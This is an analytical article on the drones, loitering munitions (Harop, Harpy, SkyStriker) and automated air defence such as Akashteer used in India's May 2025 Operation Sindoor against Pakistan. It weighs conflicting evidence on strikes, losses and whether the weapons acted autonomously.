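# Loitering munitions, drones and automated air defence in India's Operation Sindoor, May 2025

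## The four-day conflict and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Operation Sindoor is India's name for the strikes it launched on Pakistan on 7 May 2025 and for the fighting that followed until a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan's names for the conflict include Marka-e-Haq ("Battle for Justice"). Both states have nuclear weapons. Their ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, which both claim. Elsewhere they fought from a distance with missiles, drones and loitering munitions. A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a review of the early evidence, the political scientist Christopher Clary counts this as the first clash in which India and Pakistan both used drones to damage each other. India reportedly used munitions that home in on radar signals, and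 it credited much of its defence to Akashteer, an army network that merges radar data and directs guns and missiles. It is much harder to establish how far machines, rather than people, chose the targets.

### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. A relatively new militant group, the Resistance Front, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 23 April, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs the rivers the two countries share, and its military headquarters began preparing options for a strike.

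Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India hit nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Seven were close to Indian-administered Kashmir, and the army appears to have attacked those with guided artillery and drone-delivered munitions. The air force used cruise missiles and glide bombs against the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, which are deeper in Pakistani Punjab and have long-standing links to anti-India militant groups. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians. Clary doubts that many militants were present, since Pakistan had ample warning and had been reducing the number of people at likely targets. Most of the evidence suggests that Pakistani forces shot down several Indian aircraft in the same hours.

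Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones over northern and western India but publicly denied it. India responded by using loitering munitions against Pakistani air-defence radars. On the night of 9–10 May, the most violent, Pakistan added short-range ballistic missiles and larger attack drones. India announced strikes on eleven sites: seven air bases, a drone and command facility at Murid, and three radar stations. One of the air bases, Nur Khan, is close enough to Islamabad for the blasts to wake people there.

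By that morning the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, was passing messages between the two governments. The two armies' directors of military operations agreed on a ceasefire by telephone at about 3:30 that afternoon, Indian time. Clary's Stimson Center paper puts the total dead below 200 and attributes more than 50 of the deaths, and plausibly a majority, to shelling and gunfire near the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir. India did not publish the names of six service personnel killed in the operation until June 2026, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026).

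### The aircraft lost on 7 May

Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets that first night. India neither confirmed nor denied losses at the time, but said all its pilots were safe. Independent evidence suggests that India lost at least one jet but fewer than six. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified the wreckage at two of them as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, French-built types that Pakistan does not fly. Reuters, citing local officials, reported three aircraft down in Kashmir alone, and video of a possible fourth crash site circulated later. Clary concludes that Pakistan brought down "up to four". Walter Ladwig of King's College London counts at least two in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026). Peter Layton, an Australian air-power scholar, counts two or perhaps three in *The four-day near-peer air war* (2025), but he lists a Rafale, a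 MiG-29 and possibly an Su-30, so the accounts also differ on the types of aircraft lost.

The cause of the Indian aircraft losses is also unsettled. The best-supported explanation is the PL-15, a Chinese long-range air-to-air missile, fired from Pakistan's Chinese-built J-10C fighters. A US official told Reuters that J-10s had brought down Indian aircraft, and people in India recovered PL-15 debris. In Layton's account, one missile, fired from about 180 km away, hit a Rafale. A radar aircraft reportedly supplied the target's position, which would have let the fighter keep its own radar off and left the Indian pilot less than a minute's warning. A retired Indian general thinks the HQ-9, a Chinese ground-based missile system, is the more likely cause. Clary does not rule out friendly fire.

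The dispute over aircraft losses was still going on in late 2026. Prokerala's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) reported that in June Indian officials had pointed to a maintenance tender covering all 36 of the country's Rafales as proof that none was lost. In November the aviation publisher FlightGlobal listed 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35, and seven Pakistani Erieye radar aircraft, down from nine, according to Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026). India's defence ministry rejected the count and insisted that all 36 Rafales were intact, according to Gujarat Samachar's *ભારતના 36માંથી 4 રાફેલ જેટ ગુમ?* (Sipai, 2026). The tender describes the fleet on paper, and the FlightGlobal directory gives its compilers' estimate. The photographed wreckage remains better evidence than either, because neither shows what happened to a particular aircraft.

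### Why India spared Pakistan's air defences, then attacked them

Air forces often attack working air defences before operating within their reach. This is called suppression of air defences, and it involves destroying radars and missile batteries or frightening their crews into switching them off. India did not do this on 7 May but began on 8 May.

Most analysts attribute the omission to political restraint. India wanted to punish militant groups without appearing to start a war with the Pakistani military, and its first statement stressed that it had hit no military targets. Bombing radar sites would probably have killed soldiers and contradicted that message. At a public seminar after the conflict, an Indian defence attaché blamed the aircraft losses on political limits on what the air force could strike. Senior Indian commanders deny that politicians interfered. The analyst Adrien Fontanellaz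 says the armed forces may have imposed the limits themselves. Ladwig, who favours the political restraint explanation, acknowledges that he infers it from the pattern of targets and has no direct evidence of an order.

Others attribute the losses to military misjudgement. Layton calls them an intelligence failure because India underestimated the range of Pakistan's air-to-air missiles, which left Indian aircraft vulnerable even inside their own airspace. Fontanellaz blames both Indian misjudgement and Pakistani tactical skill. Tom Cooper and colleagues, in a book-length history that Ladwig cites, add that Pakistan's fighters failed to intercept the strike formations and instead hit aircraft patrolling over India.

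The two readings are compatible, because restraint explains India's choice of targets and misjudgement explains why it thought the risk was acceptable. But the second reading weakens a conclusion that people often draw from the first, that India lost its aircraft because of politics. If fighters fired the fatal missiles with help from an airborne radar, attacks on ground radars and missile batteries would have removed only part of the danger. Ladwig claims only that even limited suppression might have struck a better balance between signalling and protecting aircraft.

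India again gave a political reason for the change on 8 May, presenting the radar attacks as a reply to Pakistan's overnight drones "in the same domain, with the same intensity". The attacks also had a military benefit. Every radar destroyed made Indian aircraft safer in a later, larger round of fighting, and an air force that had just lost several jets had good reason to want that. According to Layton, India had also suspended crewed flights for two days, which left expendable munitions as an obvious way to keep attacking.

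### Automated, AI-enabled and autonomous

Whether any of these weapons was autonomous depends partly on the definition, and no treaty defines the term. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and failed to open negotiations on legal rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the meeting agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban.

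The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Several states use a similar definition. After a person activates the weapon, it attacks when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature or shape of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

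"Automated" is a broader term that covers any system that carries out fixed steps on its own, such as merging the tracks from several radars or working out which gun is nearest to a drone. "AI-enabled" means that some step in the software relies on artificial intelligence, such as a model that has learned from examples to tell a drone from a bird. The term does not specify who or what decides to attack. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each attack.

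A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. A drone approaches an air-defence post near a border at night. A network combines the readings of two radars into one track, marks it as hostile and proposes a gun to engage it. The gun turns to follow the drone but fires only when an officer approves. Meanwhile, the same army has launched a loitering munition across the border to look for air-defence radars, without knowing which will be on when it arrives. The munition's receiver picks up a signal that matches a stored profile, and the munition dives on the source.

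Now suppose the officer falls asleep. No one acts on the network's proposal and the gun does not fire, but the munition still attacks. Under the ICRC's definition, only the munition is acting as an autonomous weapon. The network is a decision-support tool, and the ICRC excludes such tools from its definition even when they use AI. The gun aims automatically but needs a human in the loop to fire.

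Small changes can determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous. If the gun fires by itself at anything that approaches above a set speed, it is an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC already classes the close-in guns that protect ships this way. If an officer watches and can stop the firing, the gun is still autonomous, but it is a *supervised* autonomous weapon. Militaries run almost all such systems under this kind of supervision today. If an operator instead watches the munition's video, picks out one radar and orders the dive, the munition only locks on to a target that a person has chosen, and that function alone does not make it autonomous.

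In all of these cases, whether a system uses AI does not determine whether it is an autonomous weapon. The network might use a sophisticated learned model and still only make recommendations, while the munition might simply compare incoming pulses with a list. The ICRC's examples of autonomous weapons include landmines, which need no AI.

### What the evidence can show

If a weapon can work in more than one mode, it is hard to tell which mode was used in May 2025. Most of the public evidence covers which weapons the two sides used and what they damaged, and little of it describes what happened between launch and impact.

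Official briefings supply times, places and numbers that are available nowhere else, but both governments had reasons to shape them. Pakistan denied its drone raids until the last night despite abundant video of Indian guns and missiles firing at unidentified targets. It also alleged that Indian missiles had fallen on the Indian city of Amritsar, for which Clary found no evidence. He judges India more restrained in its claims, though it also made some without support. A recent example is in the Indian defence ministry's annual report, released in September 2026, which credits the S-400, a Russian-made long-range air-defence system, with downing a Pakistani "special-mission aircraft" at 314 km but does not name the type, according to 劉 (2026), in *314公里遠程擊落巴國軍機！印度稱S-400創最遠距離地對空導彈擊殺*, for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Outsiders are not necessarily more reliable. In July 2026 Donald Trump said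 eleven jets were downed but did not say whose they were, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Claims 11 Jets Were Downed in India-Pakistan Conflict Last Year* (2026).

Admissions against a government's own interest deserve more weight. The BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025) reported that on 8 May Pakistan denied India had knocked out an air-defence system in Lahore. But Pakistan's military acknowledged that one drone had wounded four soldiers and partly damaged equipment. That admission falls short of India's claim but makes it more credible. India also conceded limited damage at four of its own stations on 10 May.

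Debris photographs can identify a weapon and, if the location is reliable, show that it reached a given area, but they are poor evidence of what it achieved. Fragments of a munition look much the same to an outsider whether gunners shot it down or it exploded near its target. India treats the unexploded PL-15s on its soil as proof that they missed. A broken wing also cannot show whether an operator approved the final dive. A lack of photographs is hard to interpret too. India reported several hundred drone attacks by 9 May, but Clary found no images of drone debris in India from the mornings of 8 or 9 May.

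Commercial satellite images are harder for either government to manipulate, and they show damage from large explosions best. They confirm Indian hits at most of the air bases that India named, including cratered runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan. They are much less useful for detecting damage from drones and loitering munitions, whose small warheads can wreck a radar antenna without leaving a mark visible from orbit. Clary makes this point about both India's Harops and Pakistan's Yiha-III drones. The Yiha-III's warhead is perhaps a tenth the size of a cruise missile's, or smaller. In May 2025 Clary knew of no commercial image that confirmed damage at the Chunian or Pasrur radar sites. Ladwig, writing nine months later, says open-source imagery suggests damage to key sensors at both.

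Later reconstructions put these fragments in order and leave out the worst rumours. Clary called his a first rough draft. Ladwig cross-checked official statements, press reports, satellite analysis and debris photographs, and he presents his conclusions as inferences. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ladwig cites Clary for much of the sequence, including the debris from India's attacks on radars. Layton also cites Clary, along with Indian and Pakistani newspapers, so a fact that appears in all three accounts may come from a single photograph.

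As of December 2026, neither India nor Pakistan appears to have published the radar tracks, launch times, operator commands or munition video that would show who or what selected each target. Analysts therefore have to judge how autonomous a strike was from the weapon's capabilities, without knowing which mode its crew used.

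## Harop, Harpy and SkyStriker: how they work and what they did

A cruise missile flies to a target that planners chose before launch, usually a building or a runway. A reusable armed drone can circle for hours, fire a missile and return to base, but it is expensive and a competent air defence will often shoot it down. A loitering munition can wait in the air like the drone but makes only one trip, like the missile. Its user can launch it before knowing exactly where the target is and does not need to recover it. This makes it useful for hunting air-defence radars, which can move at short notice and emit no signal when switched off.

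### One Harop flight

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harop, an aircraft 2.5 m long with a 3 m wingspan. The crew launches it from a canister, and it flies to a holding area, where it can circle. It can stay in the air for more than six hours in total. A camera sends video to an operator, who can be up to 200 km away.

Suppose the operator is looking for a radar that intelligence reports place near a village. The operator searches the video, finds a vehicle with an antenna on its roof, checks what is next to it and marks it as the target, whether it is parked or moving. The Harop's software then keeps the vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers the dive. The operator can still call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. Otherwise the Harop hits the vehicle and detonates its 16 kg warhead, which is enough to wreck an antenna but not a bunker.

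In this mode, the Harop automates the flying, the waiting and the final steering, but a person picks the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. According to some published descriptions, the Harop also has a radar-homing receiver, which would let it attack without an operator choosing the target. Identifying a weapon as a Harop therefore does not establish whether a person or the weapon selected the target.

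The Harop is also slow. Its top speed is about 417 km/h, so it needs nearly half an hour to cover 200 km, and old anti-aircraft guns can hit it.

### The Harpy and the radar crew's dilemma

The Harpy, from which the company developed the Harop, needs no operator after launch. Before launch, the crew loads a search area and the signal characteristics of the target radars. The munition circles the area until it receives pulses that match those characteristics, then dives at their source. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy can pull up and resume its search.

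A radar crew that keeps transmitting guides the Harpy to itself. If the crew switches the radar off, they will probably survive, but the air defence loses that radar's coverage for as long as they think a Harpy may be overhead.

The Harpy meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. People decide where it searches and for which types of radar, but nobody approves the attack on a particular radar or sees what is next to that radar. Vayu Aerospace, an Indian aviation magazine, traces triangular-winged munitions like it to the Dornier DAR, a German programme of the 1980s that studied cheap, expendable strike drones.

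### SkyStriker and the camps hit on 7 May

The SkyStriker is a smaller weapon, with a quiet electric motor and a warhead of 5 or 10 kg. The Israeli company Elbit Systems designed it, and Elbit's joint venture with the Indian firm Alpha Design builds it in Bengaluru. Elbit markets it for attacks on targets that an operator has designated, so in normal use it resembles the Harop more than the Harpy.

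Indian press accounts credit SkyStrikers with hitting militant camps on 7 May. There is fairly good evidence that India used some kind of small munition delivered by drone. Clary's Stimson Center paper cites debris that Pakistan reportedly recovered that day, but does not name a model.

In a lecture in August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, said that the service chiefs had first planned to use only drones, loitering munitions and guided artillery shells, according to Sushant Singh in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor*. The defence minister then insisted on adding Bahawalpur, which was out of range of those weapons, so the air force had to take part. At an event in September 2025, Chauhan had already explained the decision not to rely on drones alone, according to Dwivedi (2025) in *Why India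 used air power, not drones, in Operation Sindoor*.

Bahawalpur is about 100 km from the border, within reach of a Harop, so the detail about range means the munitions in the original plan were probably shorter-ranged. That fits the SkyStriker, but also the Nagastra-1, a small Indian-made munition that *Silent Wings over Vermilion Skies* (Pradhan, 2025) discusses alongside the Harpy. Chauhan's account supports the claim that loitering munitions were used against the camps near Kashmir, but the claim that the SkyStriker was one of them still depends on press reports.

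### The strikes on radars, 8 and 9 May

The evidence is better for the attacks on Pakistan's air defences. On the morning of 8 May, India said it had struck radars and other air-defence systems at several places and had "neutralised" one radar at Lahore, which could mean it was destroyed, damaged or merely not transmitting. Pakistani sources listed 11 sites where Indian drones had attacked or Pakistani gunners had intercepted them. Pakistan's military admitted that four soldiers had been wounded and equipment had suffered "partial damage" at Lahore. Officials said another attack had killed a civilian.

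People in several parts of Pakistan found debris that matched the Harpy and the Harop, along with pieces of the Banshee, a British-made drone normally used as a target for gunnery practice. India probably used the Banshees as decoys, to make Pakistani crews turn on their radars and track what looked like an attacking aircraft. A radar that does this reveals its position and signal to any Harpy circling nearby. A May 2025 collection of press clippings from DRDO, India's defence research agency, lists two Indian newspaper articles about "dummy aircraft" that fooled or lured Pakistani radars.

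If India used Harpys, that would matter a good deal for the question of autonomy. A Harpy has no camera through which an operator could choose a target, so one that attacked a radar almost certainly selected it without a person's approval. But Clary describes the debris only as consistent with the Harpy and the Harop, which are closely related, and he relies on Indian press reports for the claim that India used both.

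India attacked again on the night of 8–9 May. It said it had sent armed drones against four air-defence sites and that one drone had destroyed a radar. Clary found less documentation of this round than of the first.

India also claims to have destroyed radars at Chunian, Pasrur and Arifwala, all in Pakistani Punjab. Ladwig attributes the attacks on Chunian and Pasrur to loitering munitions, but he does not cite a specific image of the damage he reports. Usman Haider disagrees, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* that no commercial imagery supports the Indian claim at any of the three sites. India was also firing missiles on 10 May, and its announced targets for that day included three radar stations. If these were the same sites, even a clear photograph of a broken antenna would not show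 which weapon had hit it.

### What Pakistan's count of 77 can show

On 8 May Pakistan's military said it had shot down all 25 Israeli-made drones India had sent, though it also admitted that one had caused damage. It then claimed another 48 between that evening and midday on 9 May, and state media gave a running total of 77. That leaves 29 for the first round, so the military must have added four to its original figure.

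If Pakistan's count of 77 is complete and one more drone got through, India used 78 drones with one admitted success, a success rate of about 1.3 per cent. The rate is higher if India's claims are true. The table assumes that each success took one munition and that Pakistan's 77 include none of the successful munitions.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Drones in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
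| The damage Pakistan admitted | 1 | 78 | 1.3% |
| India's claims of one radar on 8 May and one on 9 May | 2 | 79 | 2.5% |
| Those two, plus Chunian, Pasrur and Arifwala | 5 | 82 | 6.1% |

The last row favours India because it is based on the assumptions that loitering munitions hit all three disputed radars and that none of the three is the radar India had already claimed on 9 May.

All three percentages are probably wrong, because nobody outside the two militaries knows how many munitions India launched. Some of the 77 were presumably Banshees. If 40 of them were, the first row becomes one success in 38, or 2.6 per cent, and the 40 decoys may have served their purpose by drawing fire. The count may also include munitions that missed, crashed or ran out of fuel, since Haider points out that public data do not separate these from drones that Pakistan shot down or jammed. But India's real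 success rate would be lower if other munitions fell in empty country and were never found.

Pakistan's count of 77 drones probably includes several types, not just Harops. Press reports in 2019 put the Indian air force's fleet at around 110 Harops, with another 54 on order. If all 77 drones had been Harops, India would have lost nearly half of that combined total in two days. This is possible, and India may have bought more since 2019.

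The Indian government's Press Information Bureau claimed in May 2025 that loitering munitions had a devastating effect, "each finding and destroying high-value targets". But the general who was India's most senior officer at the time later described one that found no target.

### The munition that found no radar

In his August 2026 lecture at the Vivekananda International Foundation in New Delhi, given after he had retired, Chauhan said that India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha, apparently before it struck the air base there. He said that such a munition can loiter for about two hours and that "once it does not find a target, it comes down and hits somewhere", according to Webindia123's *Anil Chauhan made Operation Sindoor's success clear* (2026). He thought that one "must have" hit the nearby Kirana Hills, where he said Pakistan has nuclear facilities.

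Chauhan offered this inference as a possible explanation for Pakistani media pictures of smoke over the hills, and he did not cite video or flight data from the munition. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier statement by Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who ran air operations during the conflict and told reporters on 12 May 2025, "We have not hit Kirana Hills." Chauhan said Bharti had rightly clarified that India "did not target" the hills, which is a narrower denial than Bharti's statement that India had not hit them.

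Others doubt that it was an accident. IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) quotes Dhruv Katoch, a retired major general, as saying that something had hit the hills "very, very accurately". That would be odd for a munition that came down wherever its flight time ran out. But this is one officer's opinion, and accuracy can't be judged without knowing the aim point.

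The type of munition is also uncertain. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) said it was a Harop. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) said it was "likely" a Harop, and Chauhan does not name a type in the published quotations. His description fits a Harpy at least as well, because he spoke of a munition that was itself looking for radars and did not mention an operator. Two hours is also short for a Harop, although he may have left out the time it needed to reach Sargodha.

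The difference affects whether anyone controlled the munition at the end. If it was a Harop with a working video link, its operator could presumably have steered it onto empty ground. But Sargodha is roughly 180 km from the nearest Indian-held territory, close to the limit of that link, so the operator may have lost contact. If it was a Harpy, no one was watching. On either reading of Chauhan's account, neither a person nor the munition selected the hills as a target, and the munition came down there because its search had ended.

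### Did the radar strikes open the way for 10 May?

Haider thinks loitering munitions did poorly. He calls the ratio of radars knocked out to drones launched "almost negligible" and knows of only one public case in which an Indian drone got past Pakistan's defences and caused damage. He expects both air forces to turn next time to anti-radiation missiles, which fly fast and home in on radar signals.

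Ladwig reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his account, the Harops and Harpys disabled fixed radars on 8 and 9 May, a job air forces used to give to crewed aircraft, and this gave India more freedom to carry out its larger strikes on 10 May. He considers them a cost-effective way to suppress air defences, but thinks India needs to integrate them better with electronic warfare and real-time targeting.

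Haider is right that there is little public evidence of destroyed radars, but his ratio is a poor measure of suppression because it leaves out radars that crews keep off for fear of a Harpy. Pakistan cannot use those radars while they are off. Ladwig says that Harpys encouraged Pakistani crews to limit their transmissions, but he does not show how long any radar stayed off.

Part of Haider's argument for missiles also supports using loitering munitions. India already had two anti-radiation missiles, the Martel and the Kh-31P, with ranges of 60 and 110 km. Haider thinks India held them back because the aircraft carrying them would have had to fly too close to Pakistan's defences. Loitering munitions put no pilot at risk, and they can wait for a radar to come back on, while a missile reaches the area within minutes. The Rudram-II, an Indian missile with a reported range of 300 km, would let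 aircraft fire from farther away. Haider may therefore be right to favour missiles for the next conflict, even if his criticism of this one is too harsh.

Ladwig's argument is weak for a different reason, because he cites Clary for the hit near Lahore but claims more than Clary does. Pakistan admitted partial damage to "equipment", which Ladwig reports as partial damage to a radar. Ladwig also writes that debris analysis suggested India had neutralised a radar there, but the debris Clary describes shows only that the attack took place, and Clary's evidence of damage is Pakistan's admission.

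The events of 10 May do not prove the argument either. India's missiles had already hit Muridke and Bahawalpur on 7 May without India suppressing any radars. Suppression could have made the aircraft that launched the missiles safer, and there is no good evidence that India lost any on the last night. But Clary found no sign that crewed aircraft from either country crossed the border on any of the four days, and he takes this to mean that both sides still respected each other's air defences at the end.

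The claim is also harder to extend to India's 10 May targets in Sindh, which included Sukkur, Jacobabad and Bholari. These bases are hundreds of kilometres from Lahore and the three disputed radar sites, which are all in eastern Punjab. Putting a radar near Lahore out of action would not have helped the aircraft that attacked those bases. Indian drones had also attacked around Karachi, in Sindh, on 8 May, but Pakistan admitted damage to its air defences only at Lahore.

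Ladwig's case is most plausible at Sargodha, where Chauhan's lecture supports the claim that loitering munitions came before the strike that cratered the runway. But the munition Chauhan described found no target, and he did not explain why, so it could support either analyst. In Haider's ratio, it counts as one more drone that hit no radar. If it found nothing because Pakistani crews had switched off their radars for fear of it, it did what Ladwig says these weapons are meant to do.

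## Pakistan's drone waves and the Akashteer air-defence network

Pakistan's drones gave Indian radar crews much the same dilemma that the Harpy gave Pakistani crews. If they switched on their radars to deal with the drones, Pakistani listening posts could locate them, but if they kept the radars off, some drones might get through unseen. India says its automated networks solved this problem, but most of the public information about the raids, including the number of drones, also comes from India.

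### A mass launch rather than a swarm

Indian accounts often describe the raids as swarm attacks. Retired Air Vice Marshal Vohra, in *Operation Sindoor* (2025), lists "swarm drones" among the weapons Pakistan sent. The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so if gunners shoot down the one watching a radar, another takes over without a new order. From the ground, a swarm can look identical to a mass launch, in which each drone follows its own route or operator and losing one does not change what the others do.

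Nobody appears to have published evidence, such as a recovered data link, that Pakistan's drones coordinated in this way. ThePrint's *IAF achieved air superiority in Op Sindoor, forced Pakistan to seek ceasefire* (2026) quotes at length from the fullest account of the raids, a study by the military historian Adrien Fontanellaz for the Centre d'Histoire et de Prospective Militaires, a Swiss think tank. Fontanellaz says attack drones flew within or behind formations of decoys, ready to hit any Indian position that opened fire. Planners can arrange that by choosing routes and launch times, so "mass launch" fits the evidence better.

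Most of the aircraft were small and cheap, but two types were more capable. The Songar is a Turkish drone that carries a small weapon, and the Yiha-III is a Turkish-designed drone that dives on its target. Indian officials identified the Songar from debris but called the finding preliminary. According to Fontanellaz, on the second night Pakistan also flew Bayraktar TB2s and Akincis, larger Turkish drones that fire guided munitions from higher altitudes.

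Dinakar Peri, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), thinks the small drones were mainly meant to saturate India's defences and to map them. Saturation means sending more targets than a defence can track or engage at once. Suppose ten drones fly together at 100 km/h towards a gun with a range of 4 km. They cross that distance in 144 seconds. If the gun needs 20 seconds for each drone, it can hit seven, and the other three will get past. If the drones arrive five minutes apart, it can hit all ten. Saturation therefore depends on how many drones reach one place at one time, which a total for the whole night does not show.

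Drones can map air defences even if the defenders shoot down every one. The mapping works if a radar tracks a decoy and a Pakistani receiver records the radar's signal.

### How many drones?

India's first statement, the Press Information Bureau's *PAKISTAN'S BID TO ESCALATE NEGATED* (2025), named 15 places that Pakistan had tried to hit with drones and missiles on the night of 7–8 May. They ran from Srinagar in the north to Bhuj near the Arabian Sea. Fontanellaz says that Pakistan used more than 300 drones in that wave and that its fighters also fired CM-400AKG missiles, which home in on radar signals.

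The Indian military put the number of drones on the second night, 8–9 May, at 300 to 400, across 36 locations, according to the Embassy of India, Rabat's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025). Fontanellaz puts it at about 600. He writes that a third wave, from 8 p.m. on 9 May until 1:30 a.m. on 10 May, was even larger and targeted only air bases and the S-400 batteries near them. Peri writes that Pakistan fired over 600 drones "in one go" but does not give the date.

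Layton reports a much lower total of about 600 drones, which is how many India assessed it had engaged across the whole war. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, a French summary of Fontanellaz's study, says Pakistan used more than a thousand.

| Source | Period | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Fontanellaz, in ThePrint | 7–8 May | More than 300 launched |
| Indian military, in Embassy of India, Rabat | 8–9 May | 300–400 attempting to enter |
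| Fontanellaz, in ThePrint | 8–9 May | About 600 launched |
| Peri, in Carnegie Endowment | One unspecified occasion | More than 600 fired |
| Layton | Whole conflict | About 600 engaged |
| Theatrum Belli | Whole conflict | More than 1,000 used |

Some of the difference arises because a count of drones launched includes those that crashed on the way or turned back, which India may never have engaged. India also announced its figure for 8–9 May within hours, when it could only be approximate.

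Definitions cannot explain the whole gap, though. If Fontanellaz's third wave was larger in drones as well as in aircraft and rockets, his three waves add up to more than 1,500. He also says that guns destroyed more than half of Pakistan's drones, which would be over 750, more than Layton's total for all weapons combined. At least one of these figures must be wrong. Someone may have turned a one-night figure of 600 into a total for the war, or the reverse.

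Layton's number of sites differs because it comes from a different night. Layton pairs the 300–400 drones with 26 locations and damage to four air bases, but both the "more than 26 locations" and the damage come from the next morning's briefing, which covered the night of 9–10 May, according to the Embassy of India, Hanoi's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025). Dividing India's drone count by the 36 sites for the correct night gives 8 to 11 drones per site, compared with 12 to 15 using Layton's pairing. Fontanellaz's count of 600 drones would give about 17. Ten drones spread over a night should not overwhelm a well-defended site, but some sites probably faced many more than the average.

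Pakistan gave no count for the first two nights because it denied the raids. At the briefing on 9 May, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, called the denial "blatantly farcical". For the third night, however, Pakistan's air force claimed that drones and air-launched weapons had struck 34 targets at Indian air stations, according to Colombo journalist Balachandran's digest of Fontanellaz's study.

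The videos of Indian guns firing make the denial hard to believe, but they do not confirm the numbers. If guns had shot down half of the 300 drones on the first night, about 150 wrecks should have been lying in India the next morning. At the 9 May briefing, officials mentioned drone debris but did not say how many wrecks India had recovered. Without a count of wrecks, the figures are best read as estimates from Indian observers and radar operators, who may have counted some drones twice.

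Fontanellaz's independence is also disputed. In May 2026 he contributed to a paper with an Indian think tank, the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, to mark the operation's first anniversary. Bilal (2026), who argues Pakistan's side in *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, says the Swiss study "reads like an amplification of the aggressor's narrative". That is too harsh, since the study also says that India's air force "suffered a serious setback" on 7 May. But Pakistan's denial left Fontanellaz with little except Indian accounts of the drone raids.

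### What Akashteer does with a drone

Akashteer's official name is the Automated Air Defence Control and Reporting System. In March 2023, the state-owned company Bharat Electronics won a contract to supply it for 19.82 billion rupees (about $240 million), according to Janes. The army began receiving it in April 2024.

Two radars may report the same small drone a few seconds apart as it crosses the border at low altitude. If the reports agree on position, speed and direction, Akashteer's software treats them as one aircraft and draws one track. Without this step, two gun crews might each prepare for a different drone when there is only one. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*, the control room, radars and guns all receive the same picture.

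The network then has to tell friend from foe. A military aircraft can answer a coded radio query and an airliner has a flight plan. Small drones and birds have neither a coded reply nor a flight plan, so these checks cannot tell them apart. Airliners were a problem in May 2025 because Pakistan kept its airspace open during the raids. At the 9 May briefing, Indian officers showed flight-tracking data for an Airbus that had landed at Lahore at 9:10 p.m. during an air-defence alert. They accused Pakistan of using airliners as a shield and said India's air force had held back to protect them.

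Once the track counts as hostile, the software matches it with a weapon. Defstrat's *India's Multi-layered Air Defence Network* (2025), a trade-journal article, lists Akash missiles and L-70 guns among the choices. A gun makes more sense against a cheap drone within its range, and a missile against a faster or more distant target. A person or an automated system then has to authorise the shot.

If the drone is heading for an air base, the air force also needs to know about it. Its own network, the Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), merges data from ground and airborne radars across the country and controls air force weapons from shoulder-fired missiles to the S-400. Akashteer does the same for the army over the areas where it expects to fight. Because the two networks are connected, army radar data can alert an air force battery to a drone that the battery's own radar has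 not detected.

It is unclear how complete this arrangement was in May 2025. Defstrat says the army had deployed just over 100 of a planned 455 Akashteer units by early 2025, though it may have put most of them in the west. The journal also describes a Joint Air Defence Centre that merges the two services' data, but says the first one was fully working only in "mid-2025". The Press Information Bureau says Akashteer connects smoothly with Trigun, the navy's equivalent, but Vohra, writing in the same year, describes Trigun as still in development.

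### Who authorises fire, and whether it is AI

Neither Bharat Electronics nor the army appears to have said publicly who gives the order to fire. The Press Information Bureau's text refers to "automated, real-time engagement decisions", which could mean that the software chooses a weapon or that it orders the shot. The bureau uses "autonomous" only for monitoring low-level airspace. Organiser's *Akashteer by BEL* (2025) quotes a statement in which Bharat Electronics credits "Ground-based Defence Systems integrated with Akashteer". This wording suggests that Akashteer is a system for directing weapons rather than a weapon itself.

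Defstrat goes further and says that the IACCS enabled "automated weapons release permissions". This might mean that software granted permission to fire, or that an officer granted it and the software passed it on to the right battery. The article does not explain which, and it names neither an individual author nor a source for the claim.

M. V. Shashidhar writes in Business Standard's *We should get a counter-UAS system soon* (2026) that India has still not settled whether a soldier at a forward post may fire at a drone without approval from a headquarters four levels up. Since the dispute is over which person may approve a shot, a person presumably approves it now. Shashidhar is discussing counter-drone equipment in general, so this does not prove how each gun under Akashteer worked in May 2025, but it makes a human in the loop the most likely arrangement.

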